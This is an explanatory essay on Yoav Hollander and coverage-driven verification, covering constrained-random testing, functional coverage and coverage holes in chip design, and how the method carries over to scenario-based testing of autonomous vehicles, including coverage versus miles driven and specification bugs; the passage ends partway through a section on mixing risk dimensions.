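# Yoav Hollander on coverage-driven verification, from chips to autonomous vehicles and machine-learning systems

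## What is coverage-driven verification, and what was Hollander's part in it?

Coverage-driven verification (CDV) is a method for finding bugs in complicated systems, especially computer chips, by running them many times on random inputs. One program generates the inputs, another checks each run for wrong behaviour, and a tally records which of the planned situations have occurred. Engineers then target the missing situations in the next runs. Most of this happens in simulation before manufacturing, because fixing a mistake in a finished chip usually means making it again.

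Yoav Hollander has spent most of his career on this problem. According to *Yoav Hollander*, a short biography in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, he built test environments for processors at National Semiconductor and then at the Israeli design centre of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). In 1992, with help from Amos Noy, Yaron Kashai and Guy Mosenson, he developed e, a programming language for verification. Three years later he founded the company that became Verisity to sell Specman, the tool that runs e. The language is now the standard IEEE 1647, one of three verification standards whose creation Hollander says he led, in an author's note (Hollander, 2025). Cadence, a large maker of chip-design software, bought Verisity for about $315 million (Cadence, 2005). In July 2015 Hollander started a blog to explore how far CDV, the "bread-and-butter of hardware verification",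 could be applied beyond hardware. *Autonomous vehicle vision edging closer to reality with verification by Israel's Foretellix* (Sinai, 2020) reports that he founded Foretellix with Ziv Binyamini and Gil Amid in early 2018. The company sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles.

### Who originated it

Hollander writes in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) that he "co-originated" CDV. Binyamini makes a stronger claim, telling Sinai that the big chip makers all eventually adopted a method that Verisity invented. *Why Do We Need a Verification Language?* (teamspecman, 2016), by the Cadence team behind Specman, also credits Hollander, but Cadence owns the product.

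Evidence from other companies supports the more modest claim. Verisity launched Specman at the 1996 Design Automation Conference. At the same conference, two DEC engineers, Kantrowitz and Noack, presented *I'm Done Simulating; Now What?*, which explained how their team had tested the Alpha 21164 processor with pseudorandom programs, automatic checkers and tables showing which combinations of events had occurred. DEC had used pseudorandom tests for more than seven years by then. Hollander had also worked for DEC, so his work and DEC's may not be independent. Aharon, Goodman and colleagues described IBM's own test generator in *Test Program Generation for Functional Verification of PowerPC Processors in IBM*, when about a hundred engineers had used it daily for two years.

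So these techniques existed before Specman went on sale. Hollander's contribution seems to have been combining random generation, checking and coverage in one language and one tool, which he described in a patent filed in 1998, *Method and apparatus for test generation during circuit design* (Hollander, 2001). Verisity also did much to spread the idea under the name CDV. Gluska, who worked for Intel rather than Verisity, cited a Verisity white paper when describing the approach for an engineering audience in *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias* (2003). This is decent evidence that Hollander co-originated CDV, but rather weak evidence that he invented it.

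According to tomacadence (2016), in *A Personal History of Functional Verification*, wider use came with SystemVerilog, a standard language from 2005 with similar features built in. Hampton (2008), who worked for the verification company Certess, called CDV "widely adopted" but complained about what it fails to measure.

### The parts and the loop

The older way to test a chip was the directed test, a list of inputs that an engineer typed by hand for one purpose. Directed tests reach the situations somebody thought of, and each new one takes more typing. Hollander illustrates the alternative with a router chip in *Dynamic verification in one picture*, a 2017 Foretellix post. The chip receives Ethernet packets and sends each one to a destination, following instructions that arrive in special "mapping" packets. The chip is the system under test, or "device under test" in Hollander's older posts.

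Constrained-random generation produces the inputs. Engineers describe what a packet, a mapping and a neighbouring computer look like, and add constraints, which are rules that the generated values must obey (for example, a length field must match the packet's contents). A constraint solver then picks random values within those rules. Plain random bits wouldn't work, because the router would reject nearly all of them. Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes all the later random choices, so an engineer can replay a failing run by reusing its seed, or turn the same test into a different one by changing the seed. In *Combined coverage methodology speeds verification* (2003), Rosenberg, a Verisity engineer, calls this the most efficient way to increase coverage and find bugs.

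A generator can also respond to the chip while the simulation runs. Hollander's patent gives the example of certain memory controllers in which writing to a particular register should abort the transfer in progress, even if the write lands in the last clock cycle. Hitting that cycle with inputs fixed in advance is extremely difficult, but a generator that can read the simulated chip's state can wait for the cycle and then write to the register.

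Nobody has written down the right answers for random inputs, so CDV needs checkers, logic that monitors a run and reports behaviour that looks wrong. For the router, one checker confirms that every packet that goes in comes out. Others compare the chip with a reference model, a simpler program that computes what the chip should do. Kantrowitz and Noack counted which mechanisms caught DEC's bugs. Assertion checkers, which test small rules about what the design must never do, caught 34%, and a dedicated checker for the memory caches caught another 9%. Comparisons with the reference model caught 25%, and traditional tests, which checked their own answers, caught 11%.

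Functional coverage records which user-defined situations have occurred. For the router, it shows whether the tests have tried all packet types, all size ranges and all kinds of collision. Engineers name an event, list the attributes to sample when it happens, and divide the values into buckets, each of which counts as one target. They can also ask for a cross, which makes a bucket for every combination of two or more attributes. The patent illustrates the need for crosses with toys, where a set of tests may have produced every colour and every shape but never a red ball.

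What holds all this together is the verification plan, a structured list of what the team has to test. CDV tools merge the coverage from many runs and project it onto the plan, so that a manager can see which sections have had little exercise. Then the work goes round:

1. Run a batch of tests with fresh seeds.
2. Group the failures, and debug one run from each group.
3. Look for coverage holes, meaning buckets that the runs have hit too rarely or never.
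4. Change the constraints or write new tests to fill the holes, and run again.

DEC's team went through this loop with a signal that the rest of the computer uses to acknowledge the processor's commands. The delay before the acknowledgement could vary, but the coverage output showed that it had never been just one clock cycle. The engineers found out why and changed the generator's settings so that this case would occur.

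Gluska calls pure CDV, in which coverage guides the work from the start, impractical for most designs, because early on the design keeps changing and the engineers don't yet know it well enough to say what to measure. On Banias, an 80-million-transistor Intel processor for mobile computers, the team first used Specman to run random tests from an ordinary test plan, then turned to coverage once it began finding fewer new bugs.

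### A million runs for an arithmetic unit

Hollander's argument for coverage-driven verification in Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* starts from the premises that verification is never complete, because no realistic system is free of bugs, and that resources are limited. The skill therefore lies in finding as many bugs as possible within a given budget. He leaves aside how big that budget should be (a car's brakes deserve more of it than its windshield wipers). He still held this view in 2026, when he wrote in Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* that good verification should "maximize risk-reduction-per-week" whether the team gets 7% or 70% of an organization's resources.

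His worked example is a small arithmetic unit that takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for add, subtract, multiply or divide. Those 66 bits allow 2^66 possible inputs, about 74 billion billion. At a million simulated operations per second, trying them all would take some 2.3 million years. Hollander concedes that formal verification, which proves properties of a design mathematically, would probably work on something this small, but he uses the unit as a stand-in for systems where it would not. The team can do only one million runs of one operation each, so it must decide which inputs to try.

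Drawing the numbers uniformly at random would rarely test zero, which is an obvious value to worry about, especially in division. A uniform 32-bit number is zero with probability 1 in 2^32, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A million runs draw two million numbers, so the expected count of zeros is roughly 0.0005. A team would have to repeat the million-run campaign about two thousand times to expect one zero. According to Hollander, copying the mix of numbers that customers will use is also a bad idea, because that mix isn't designed to find bugs either.

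Hollander wants a "bug-finding" distribution, which engineers specify using buckets. He lists eight groups of values for each operand: zero, the largest value the format can hold, the smallest value it can hold, small negatives, big negatives, small positives, big positives, and an unrestricted random number. Crossing the groups for both operands with the four operations gives 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 buckets, and dividing the runs equally gives each bucket about 3,900.

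| Target | Chance that a million uniform runs hit it at least once | Runs that hit it with an equal split over 256 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero as either operand | about 1 in 2,150 | about 234,000 |
| Division by zero | about 1 in 17,200 | about 31,000 |
| First operand small and negative (−1,000 to −1) | about 1 in 5 | 125,000 |
| Largest value plus largest value | about 1 in 74 trillion | about 3,900 |

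Engineers can draw up that list without knowing how the unit works inside, as long as they suspect that these groups might behave differently. Those who know more can add buckets. Suppose the unit multiplies by fast table lookup when both operands are below 64, and by a slow serial method otherwise. Hollander would then add buckets on both sides of the boundary, and for operands of exactly 63, 64 and 65, where off-by-one mistakes tend to occur. Uniform testing would almost certainly never use the lookup table.

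Hollander compares this to shooting arrows through a big box of sand with stones buried unevenly in it. The stones are bugs, each arrow is a run, and a "ding" means a hit. If two small corners look suspicious, he would aim perhaps 30% of the arrows at each and the remaining 40% everywhere else, since the hunch may be wrong. A bucket is an area of the sand. One hit will usually not reveal every bug there, so the generator should return many times, picking fresh values each time. Because the runs deliberately favor likely trouble spots, the share that fail is not an estimate of how often customers will see a failure.

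### Buckets that stay empty

The arithmetic unit is easy because the tester controls its inputs directly. A harder case is a chip with a state machine (a circuit that moves between a fixed set of modes) deep inside, and a buffer that fills up when packets arrive faster than they leave. Engineers want to see each of the state machine's five states, and the buffer both full and not full. If they suspect that the two interact, they ask for the cross, meaning every combination of the two, which gives 5 × 2 = 10 buckets.

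Even ten buckets can be hard to cover, because no input directly fills the buffer or selects state four. Hollander describes the work as reaching for the target "through the thick gloves of the allowed inputs". Engineers can sometimes fill the buffer by speeding up incoming traffic and holding back outgoing traffic, and they have similar tricks for reaching a state. Doing both at once is harder, because whatever fills the buffer may also make some of the states unlikely. Random runs might cover eight of the ten buckets in an afternoon and leave the last two empty for weeks.

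Crosses are easy to define, so it is tempting to ask for too many. On Banias, one cross of back-to-back bus transactions had several million combinations. The holes in it revealed nothing specific, and Gluska's team replaced it with several smaller crosses. DEC's team decided in advance to cover each of the chip's traps (events that interrupt a running program) alone and every pair of traps together, but did not commit to covering every triple.

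### What full coverage leaves out

Code coverage, which is older than functional coverage, records which lines of the design's source code have run. A tool can extract it automatically, whereas people have to write functional coverage by hand. Each misses things that the other catches. Hollander points out that code coverage can reach 100% even if somebody forgot to implement half of the functions, because missing code has no lines to run. Rosenberg gives the example that it can't show whether two state machines have been through all their legal combinations. Functional coverage can reach 100% while some code has never run, if the design contains a feature that nobody put in the plan.

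Reaching 100% code coverage and 100% functional coverage still doesn't show that a chip is free of bugs. Hampton lists three conditions for a test to expose a bug: the faulty code must run, its effect must reach a point where it can be observed, and a checker must detect the error. Code coverage measures only the first. Every functional coverage bucket exists because someone thought of it or, as Hollander puts it, coverage should be "a reflection of our fears".

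Gluska reports that the Banias team measured 1.3 million conditions, and that coverage work took about 12% of the verification staff's effort. In the last six months before the design went to manufacture, engineers filed 360 bugs. Of these, 160 were in functions outside the coverage plan, and another 37 were in functions that the plan included, but in specific cases that it had overlooked. A further 36 came to light only after the team improved its test environments or checkers. Analysis of coverage holes led directly to 19, and 17 of those were in the most complex unit on the chip. That is a small number, and Gluska admits that the team had expected more, but judges that at least ten of the 19 would probably have escaped otherwise. The method therefore seems to have been worthwhile in the one unit where random tests were struggling.

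Hollander uses the term "pseudo-coverage" for measures where higher scores are better but there is no 100% to reach. These measures include novelty (how different a run is from all earlier runs), criticality (how close it came to a dangerous state) and closeness to triggering a known bug.

### Maximizing coverage automatically

Coverage climbs quickly at first and then flattens out. To raise it further, a verification engineer studies the holes, works out what might fill them, and writes new tests. Hollander calls this slow work for "very experienced and expensive people", which helps explain why many have tried to automate it.

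Hollander calls these attempts coverage maximization. With machine learning, a program learns how the generator's settings affect coverage, then works backwards from an empty bucket to settings that might fill it. Ziv and Fournier did something like this at IBM with Bayesian networks, which model how probabilities depend on each other. Machine learning helps most when the target belongs to a cross, where there is a structure to learn from, and less with a single isolated event. Concolic generation starts from an ordinary random run, traces back the calculations that led to some "if" in the code, and solves for an input that takes the other branch. Another technique saves a simulation when it gets close to something rare, then starts a tree of random continuations from there. In the buffer example, that would mean saving a run with the buffer nearly full and trying hundreds of different next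 steps.

Hollander thinks the goal is well worth pursuing, but in 2017 he wrote that, of the many attempts, "few tools made it into widespread, practical usage", and that he saw "no huge successes so far" for hardware. Part of the difficulty is that a maximizer will raise its score by any available means. If repeated hits on a bucket improve the score, it can replay one lucky run with the same seed and find nothing new. Building a general maximizer is harder still, because the system under test could be anything. Hollander gives the example, which he admits is somewhat absurd, of a chess program with a coverage bucket for games that the program loses. To fill that bucket, the maximizer would have to learn to beat the program at chess.

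## How does Hollander apply the method to autonomous vehicles?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) mostly has to cope with other people's behaviour. Hollander therefore randomizes scenarios, which are descriptions of traffic situations with some details left open. Feeding random pixels to the AV's cameras would be as useless as feeding random bits to the router chip, because nothing on a real road looks like that.

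In one of his examples, from Foretellix's *How to write AV scenarios (and some notes about Pegasus)* (2018), the AV approaches a traffic light as it turns yellow, with another car close behind. If the AV stops, the car behind may hit it. If the AV continues, a third car accelerates into the junction across its path. The test system controls everything except the AV, so it can vary the other cars' speeds and distances, the timing of the lights, the size of the junction, the weather and the local rules about yellow lights.

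Hollander suggests five buckets for the AV's speed when the light changes, three for the relative speed of the car behind, and four for the outcome: the AV crosses safely, the car behind hits it, the crossing car hits it, or something else goes wrong. Crossing all three attributes gives 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 buckets. (None of the four outcomes is the AV stopping safely, though Hollander does list "stop or go" among the other things a team could cover. It's easy to leave a bucket out.)

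Teams run most scenarios in simulation. One program simulates the surrounding world and sends sensor data to another, which simulates the AV and sends back its position. Foretellix's *Stuttgart impressions* (2018) also describes a popular shortcut called sensor bypass, which gives the planning software a list of nearby objects, with some errors added, instead of simulated camera and radar signals. Teams then don't have to simulate sensors accurately, which is hard, but perception goes untested. Where no good model of a component exists, engineers connect the real part to the simulator, a setup called hardware in the loop. They can also run scenarios with a real car on a test track, and merge the coverage from all these kinds of tests.

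### Why the plan follows scenarios

Hollander wants coverage to show how much of the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) a team has tested. The ODD is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work, so the verification plan has a branch for each scenario instead of one for each part of the vehicle. The tool adds up the hits in each bucket and combines them, branch by branch, into a coverage grade between 0 (nothing covered) and 1 (everything covered).

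Manufacturers and regulators can also share a plan like this. In 2018, Hollander proposed that manufacturers use one framework to look for every kind of bug, and that certification authorities use the same framework to run or assess a subset of the tests.

A single run can combine scenarios from separate branches. Hollander thought that Pegasus, a German project on approving automated driving, relied too much on "sterile" scenarios that run alone. He would, for example, mix the yellow light with a scenario in which sensors fail. If the front cameras stop working just before the junction, the AV has to use lidar to find somewhere safe to stop, but lidar measures distance with lasers and can't detect the light's colour. Someone testing the two scenarios separately might never think of this case.

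### A language for scenarios

Foretellix created the Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL) to describe scenarios. In *Measurable Safety*, Amid (2020) gives the example of a cut-in. The AV drives at 30 to 70 km/h for one to five seconds, while another car moves from 5 to 100 metres behind it to 5 to 15 metres ahead. Over the next two to five seconds, the other car changes into the AV's lane. The engineer writes little more than that, and Foretellix's tool, Foretify, picks values within the ranges to produce as many specific cut-ins as the team wants. In *Delivering Self-driving Definitions*, Berman (2020) reports that hundreds of engineers had downloaded the 120-page description of M-SDL and that Volkswagen was using the language in a pilot project.

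Foretellix also took the language to ASAM, an industry body that writes standards for vehicle testing. ASAM was working on OpenSCENARIO, an XML format suited to describing specific scenarios. Hollander attended the opening workshop in November 2018, as he describes in Foretellix's *Bridging AV verification and AV regulation* (2018). Foretellix's *Misc. stuff* (2019) reports that Amid then organized an informal discussion group on version 2.0. By April 2020, ASAM's concept document for that version used M-SDL in all its examples of a scenario language, according to Foretellix (2020).

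ASAM later split the standard in two because people were confusing versions 1.x and 2.x, according to ASAM's *Backward compatibility*. OpenSCENARIO XML is mainly for predictable, very precise scenarios. OpenSCENARIO DSL, which grew out of version 2.0, is for large-scale verification and validation, and engineers can use it to write coverage definitions and checks alongside the scenario. Version 2.2.0 of the DSL came out on 19 March 2026. ASAM (2026) lists Foretellix, BMW, Bosch and Siemens among the 26 organizations that wrote the standard, and says that this family of standards is in maintenance mode but still open to change requests. So Foretellix's approach to describing scenarios has spread well beyond the company, although a list of authors doesn't show how many people use the standard.

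The standard leaves some of the hardest work to tools. The specification (ASAM, 2026) has no built-in way to set how often each parameter value should come up, so engineers have to call outside code for that. This is a sizeable gap because Hollander's method depends heavily on choosing a distribution that finds bugs. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) knew of no open-source tool that could turn descriptions in the DSL into specific scenarios, so they built one. Their program uses a logic solver to plan what each car does, a motion planner to turn the plan into feasible paths, and a monitor to check that the simulation matched the description.

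### The missing overtakes

Foretellix's 2019 post *AV coverage and performance metrics* gives a small example of a coverage hole. A team has run an overtaking scenario 2,000 times. The overtaking car passed on the right in 500 runs and passed at 70 to 80 km/h in 90 runs, but it never did both in the same run.

Hollander gives only these counts, but they are enough to show that side and speed were not independent. A quarter of the runs were on the right, and 4.5% were in that speed range. If the two were independent, we would expect about 2,000 × 0.25 × 0.045 = 22.5 runs to have both. The chance that all 90 fast overtakes would miss the right-hand side is roughly 0.75^90, or less than one in 100 billion. Running more of the same tests will therefore probably not help much.

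Something must be linking side to speed. Perhaps a constraint slows down cars on the right, or the simulated map has no road where a fast overtake on that side is possible. The engineers have to find the cause, then either change the tests or, if the combination can't occur, delete the bucket. Foretellix's *Analyzing metrics*, part of the manual for the company's current tool, gives users the same two options. Hollander adds that the choice depends on how much weight the team gives the bucket, since some holes aren't worth filling.

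How hard the hole is to fill also depends on who is overtaking. If another car overtakes the AV, the side and speed are input coverage, because the test system drives that car and can set both. If the AV overtakes, they are output coverage, because the AV makes its own decisions and the tester can only encourage it, perhaps by putting a slow lorry in front of it and leaving the lane on the right empty.

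Amid describes tests against a UN regulation for automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h. In one of the regulation's scenarios, the car ahead of the AV changes lanes and reveals a stationary car. Coverage showed that the AV's time headway (the gap to the car ahead divided by the AV's speed) had been above three seconds in every test, so the tests had missed the close-following cases that the regulation required. Retuning the AV's settings allowed the tests to cover those cases. This is a legitimate fix, but it changes the system under test, so the new results apply only to the retuned version.

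### When is 0.7 seconds a failure?

The checker shouldn't report an error every time something hits the AV, because some collisions aren't the AV's fault. At the yellow light, the AV may stop correctly and the driver behind may still fail to brake. For some parameter values, the AV can't avoid a collision whatever it does. Hollander (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Verification*, calls the pass-fail criteria for AVs "much less well-defined" than those for electronic systems.

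Hollander's solution is to separate measuring from judging. The measurements are key performance indicators (KPIs), such as the hardest braking in a run, which matters for comfort, or the run's minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. A formula then converts one or more KPIs into a performance grade from 0 ("really bad") to 1 ("excellent"), taking the circumstances into account. If the grade falls below a threshold, the tool reports an error and somebody has to look at the run.

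Suppose the minimum time to collision is 0.7 seconds in 50 of 2,000 runs and higher in the rest. Hollander says that whether those 50 runs are errors depends on the scenario. In an extremely difficult situation, 0.7 seconds may be rather good, but in one that poses no challenge it should probably count as an error.

A made-up formula shows how this could work, since he doesn't give one. Suppose the grade is the measured time divided by the best time any driver could have achieved, and a grade below 0.5 raises an error. If another car cuts in so late that even perfect braking would leave only 0.8 seconds, a measured time of 0.7 seconds gives a grade of about 0.88, which passes. If the road was clear enough to keep 4 seconds, the same 0.7 seconds gives a grade of about 0.18, which raises an error.

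Real formulas are much harder to write, because somebody has to work out what a good driver could have done. The right grade may also depend on the country and on how much the team cares about comfort compared with safety. Teams may also change the threshold. A team with 10,000 failing runs a night may want to see only the worst ones first, whereas a developer checking a small software change may want to hear about any deterioration. This flexibility is sensible for finding bugs, but it means that an outsider who doesn't know the formulas learns little from "no errors this week". There is also no agreed formula to use instead. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published ways of measuring how dangerous a scenario is and concluded that no general, objective one exists yet.

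Some problems show up only across many runs. In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) gives the example of a 30% rise in near-collisions per kilometre in typical San Francisco traffic from one week to the next. He calls such cases "tradeoff bugs", because an AV among human drivers will always have some bad encounters and the team can only try to reduce the overall risk.

### Monday morning

The weekly routine comes from chip design. In *Stuttgart impressions*, Hollander says a large chip project may run hundreds of thousands of simulations every weekend, of which perhaps 1% fail. Some of the company's most expensive engineers then spend the start of the week debugging one short example from each cluster of similar failures. The tools may already have rerun these examples with full logging. Replaying a failing run exactly is harder with vehicles than with chips.

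For AVs, Hollander describes doing a million runs in a weekend. On Monday, the engineers check the verification plan to see which areas still have holes and whether the holes form larger uncovered regions. They compare the grades with those for the previous software release. They also go through the failures, which is called triage.

Engineers write the rules for triage. A rule can group similar failures and assign the group a severity, an owner and a ticket number. Developers then investigate further and decide what to fix. Some problems take weeks to resolve, so the rules also have to set aside known failures in the meantime. The next day's triage starts with the latest rules, so people don't have to sort the same failures twice.

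The engineers use what they learn to change the next batch of runs. If a bug reveals a whole area that nobody had considered, they write a new scenario. If many of the bugs involve junctions, they give junctions more weight in the plan. If the company decides to expand to Japan, they add driving on the left. New buckets start out empty, so the coverage grade can drop just after the team has learned something useful.

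The grade can also rise when testing hasn't improved. In Foretellix's current tool, users can exclude sections of the plan, which raises the overall grade, or change how many hits a bucket needs without rerunning anything. They can also choose between three ways of calculating the total. The standard one counts a bucket with 99 of its 100 required hits as zero, while another gives it credit for all 99. These features are reasonable for engineers deciding what to do next, but they make the grade a weak basis for comparing companies.

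### Coverage or miles?

Foretellix has nevertheless promoted coverage as a measure of safety. Foretellix (2019) advertised its technology as a way for the industry to move from "Quantity of Miles" to "Quality of Coverage". Binyamini made the argument in Automotive Testing Technology International in March 2020, just after California published its annual figures on disengagements, in which a test vehicle stops driving itself and a human takes over. He complained that many test miles are "dumb miles" that add nothing new, such as those on a straight, empty highway. A mileage total doesn't show how often another car cut in from the right, or whether that ever happened on a curve in light rain. It may also include miles driven with old software.

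There is a statistical argument too. The safety standard ISO 21448 contains a formula for how far a vehicle must drive without a hazardous event, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) writes as −ln(α)/A. Here A is the highest acceptable rate of such events, and α is the accepted risk of passing a vehicle whose true rate is that high. For α = 5%, the distance is about three times the average distance between events at the acceptable rate. If the limit is one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American average, the vehicle must drive 300 million miles without a death. If an event happens, the team can't simply extend the test, because that would raise the risk of a wrong pass above 5%.

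Few companies can drive that far before launching a product, and the old miles may no longer count after a new software release. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as the dominant response to this problem. Regulators may also be moving toward it. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a UN regulation that takes effect in January 2027 will require evidence of coverage before a country certifies an automated driving system, although Foretellix has an obvious interest in that reading.

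The best case for judging safety by miles driven now comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. They had about 3 of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap far too large to be luck. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the federal safety regulator, published the data for others to check, and adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its methods have also been peer reviewed.

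This is much better evidence than the raw totals and disengagement counts that Binyamini was criticizing, and no coverage grade could replace it. The failure rate in Hollander's bug-hunting runs isn't a crash rate. He acknowledges this limit in the Foretellix post on metrics, where he calls producing a single figure for the remaining risk "a very hard thing to do" and leaves it to safety specialists.

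Some of Binyamini's objections still apply, though. Waymo pools all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and it still hasn't driven far enough to report on deaths separately. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. A team would learn little about blizzards from even a huge number of miles in Phoenix, but it can simulate a thousand blizzards in a weekend, if the simulator is accurate enough. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before it makes the crash comparison, by checking the release against a set of acceptance criteria, and uses the crash data later to test whether that process works.

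Researchers have also tried to estimate crash rates from scenario testing. With importance sampling, they test dangerous situations disproportionately often, then correct the result for how rare those situations are on real roads. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that such approaches typically need detailed data or validated simulation models. It also cites Zhao and colleagues, who want a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and estimating how much risk remains.

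## What carries over from chip design, and what does not?

In 2015 Hollander went to his first autonomous-vehicle conference to find out whether coverage-driven verification could work for "complex socio-technical systems", in which people and procedures matter as much as machines. He described the trip in Foretellix's *My impressions from the Stuttgart Autonomous Vehicles Test & Development symposium* (2015). Since then he has mostly answered yes, and he would keep random generation within constraints, explicit coverage, and the analysis of thousands of runs together.

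Hollander would also reuse tests across configurations. His 2025 slides describe a carmaker that buys its driving software from a supplier. The carmaker can't rely on the supplier's testing alone, because its own sensors, vehicle dynamics and operational design domain (ODD) may differ, and it will bear most of the consequences of a failure. Ideally, the supplier would ship its whole test environment with the software, so the carmaker could rerun the scenarios on its own vehicle and add more.

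Much of what makes this routine for chips is missing on the road, though.

### Faking what the sensors see

A chip's inputs are already digital, so the generator can feed its output directly to the chip. An AV needs camera, lidar and radar signals that look real and agree with each other at every instant. In Foretellix's *The "Synthetic Sensor Input" problem in AV verification* (2017), Hollander writes that nobody knew a good way to turn a list of simulated objects into such signals. He had met a smaller version of the problem with graphics chips, where teams select from existing image files.

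The workarounds all had drawbacks. A recorded drive is realistic, but if the recording car turned left and the AV turns right, the rest of the recording is useless. Game engines could draw convincing streets but didn't support lidar or radar. Engineers could also build a 3D model of a real city from recordings and stage new scenarios in it, but the radar reflections were too flat for testing the sensors themselves. These models also add random patterns to walls and streets, which created a problem Hollander hadn't expected. The patterns must stay the same on every visit because some AVs navigate by recognizing a street's imperfections.

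Sensor bypass avoids all this, but it only works if the AV has separate planning software. In an end-to-end system, one trained network does everything from perception to steering, so there is nowhere to insert the list of objects. An NVIDIA executive quoted by Foretellix says that such systems "require physically based sensor simulation". Sensor simulation tools have improved, and some can now use neural networks to reconstruct a 3D scene from a logged drive. But Foretellix's *Why High-Fidelity Sensor Simulation Is Critical for AV Development and Testing* claims that only a handful of products simulate sensors effectively. Foretellix and NVIDIA sell one together, so they have a reason to say this.

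### Running the same test twice

Chip engineers take exact reruns for granted, but many AV simulators can't provide them, as Hollander complained in the 2018 Foretellix post on Stuttgart. His example is ROS, a popular open-source framework for robot software. ROS runs parts of the software as separate processes, and their relative timing depends on the computer's scheduler, so two runs with the same seed can diverge.

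Suppose engineers try to fix five bugs, then rerun the five tests that exposed them, and all five pass. If runs aren't repeatable, two of the bugs might still be there, and the reruns didn't trigger them. If an unfixed bug shows up in only half of reruns, the team needs five clean reruns for each bug to reduce the chance of missing it to about 3%.

ROS's problem can be fixed, at least in pure simulation, with a scheduler that takes all its choices from the seed. Hollander suggested this to some of the ROS developers, but they had higher priorities. The hardware problem is harder to solve. He believed, though he wasn't sure, that most machine-learning chips had no fast and accurate simulation model, in which case a team that wanted to run 1,000 simulations in parallel would have to buy 1,000 chips. These problems are serious, but they don't make the method unworkable.

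### People and trade-offs

The computers around a router follow a written protocol, but the pedestrians and drivers around an AV don't. If the simulated drivers are too good at avoiding collisions, the AV will look safer than it is, and if they are too bad, engineers will waste time on crashes that would never happen.

Cornelisse, in *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, thinks researchers are getting quite good at modelling normal driving but still struggle with rare, high-stakes situations, probably because data are sparse and people respond in different ways. Those are the situations a bug hunter most wants to simulate. Foretellix (2025) has partnered with Inverted AI to add learned models of human drivers to its scenarios. Waymo (2026) has a model of how people avoid collisions and says it can be extended to other behaviour.

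Even with perfect models of people, teams would still face tradeoff bugs, which show up only as changes in how often outcomes occur. Foretellix's *Where Machine Learning meets rule-based verification* (2017) gives the example of an AV that turns left to avoid an accident, which cuts the chance of a crash to 10%. One run in ten still ends in a crash, although the AV did the right thing. One failing run is often enough to demonstrate a bug in a chip, but for tradeoff bugs engineers have to compare rates.

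That takes many more runs. Suppose a software update raises the crash rate in this situation from 10% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs roughly 1,800 runs of each version. If the rate starts at 0.1%, detecting the same 30% relative rise takes about 200,000 runs of each. A bucket with a target of 100 hits could therefore be full long before the team had enough runs to detect the rise.

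### Spec bugs

In the cases so far, the engineers knew what the vehicle should do. Hollander defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In Foretellix's *It's the spec bugs that kill you*, he argues that most bugs that kill people and projects are spec bugs rather than implementation faults.

His main example comes from the software researcher Michael Jackson. A US soldier in Afghanistan used a GPS device to set the coordinates for an air strike, noticed the low-battery light, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The device reset the coordinates to its own location after a battery change. In Jackson's account, the strike killed the soldier and three comrades.

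The programmer had probably implemented the specification correctly, and tests based on it would have passed. Resetting to the current position is sensible for a GPS receiver, but somebody higher up had failed to work out what "don't harm the operator" implied for a battery change. Formal verification wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a proof that a design meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right.

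Hollander thinks new technologies are especially prone to spec bugs. Aviation has had decades to learn from its accidents. Avianca flight 52 ran out of fuel after its crew told air traffic control that they needed "priority" instead of declaring an emergency, and the industry then moved towards uniform cockpit language. Robots and AVs have no such history, and may also change the world around them. His slides mention a bridge to Malmö whose planners failed to anticipate how it would change travel patterns, which shows that spec bugs can spoil a project without hurting anyone.

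These cases show that spec bugs can be deadly, but not that they cause most deaths. Hollander doesn't count bugs of each kind. He calls the GPS device "probably" a spec bug and says he has no further information about it. The categories also overlap, since he concedes that all bugs come from somebody failing to think of something. It's safer to say that tests derived from a specification tend to miss whatever it leaves out. The late bugs on Banias showed how much even a competent team can leave out of its plan.

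The slides also describe a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Hollander suspects that nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. A checker that looked only for collisions would have passed this behavior.

They also mention a collision between a fire truck and a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The truck was on the wrong side of the road and running a red light. This is less clearly a spec bug, because any sensible set of requirements would include giving way to emergency vehicles. Perhaps nobody had specified what that meant for a truck coming from an unexpected direction, or perhaps the car carried out the requirement badly. Hollander uses the case mainly to argue for testing unusual combinations.

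### What mixing can find

His remedy starts with what he calls "shallow" mixing. The team combines many risk dimensions, such as weather, road layout, equipment faults and the behaviour of other drivers, but treats each one coarsely.

A made-up example shows why this is a good bet. If a test has ten dimensions with five values each, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, full combinations, too many to cover in a weekend of a million runs. But an accident may depend on only a few of the dimensions. If each run picks every value at random, any particular combination of three values, such as a fire truck, the wrong side of the road and a red light, turns up in about one run out of 125, or about 8,000 times in the weekend. A combination of six turns up about 64 times.

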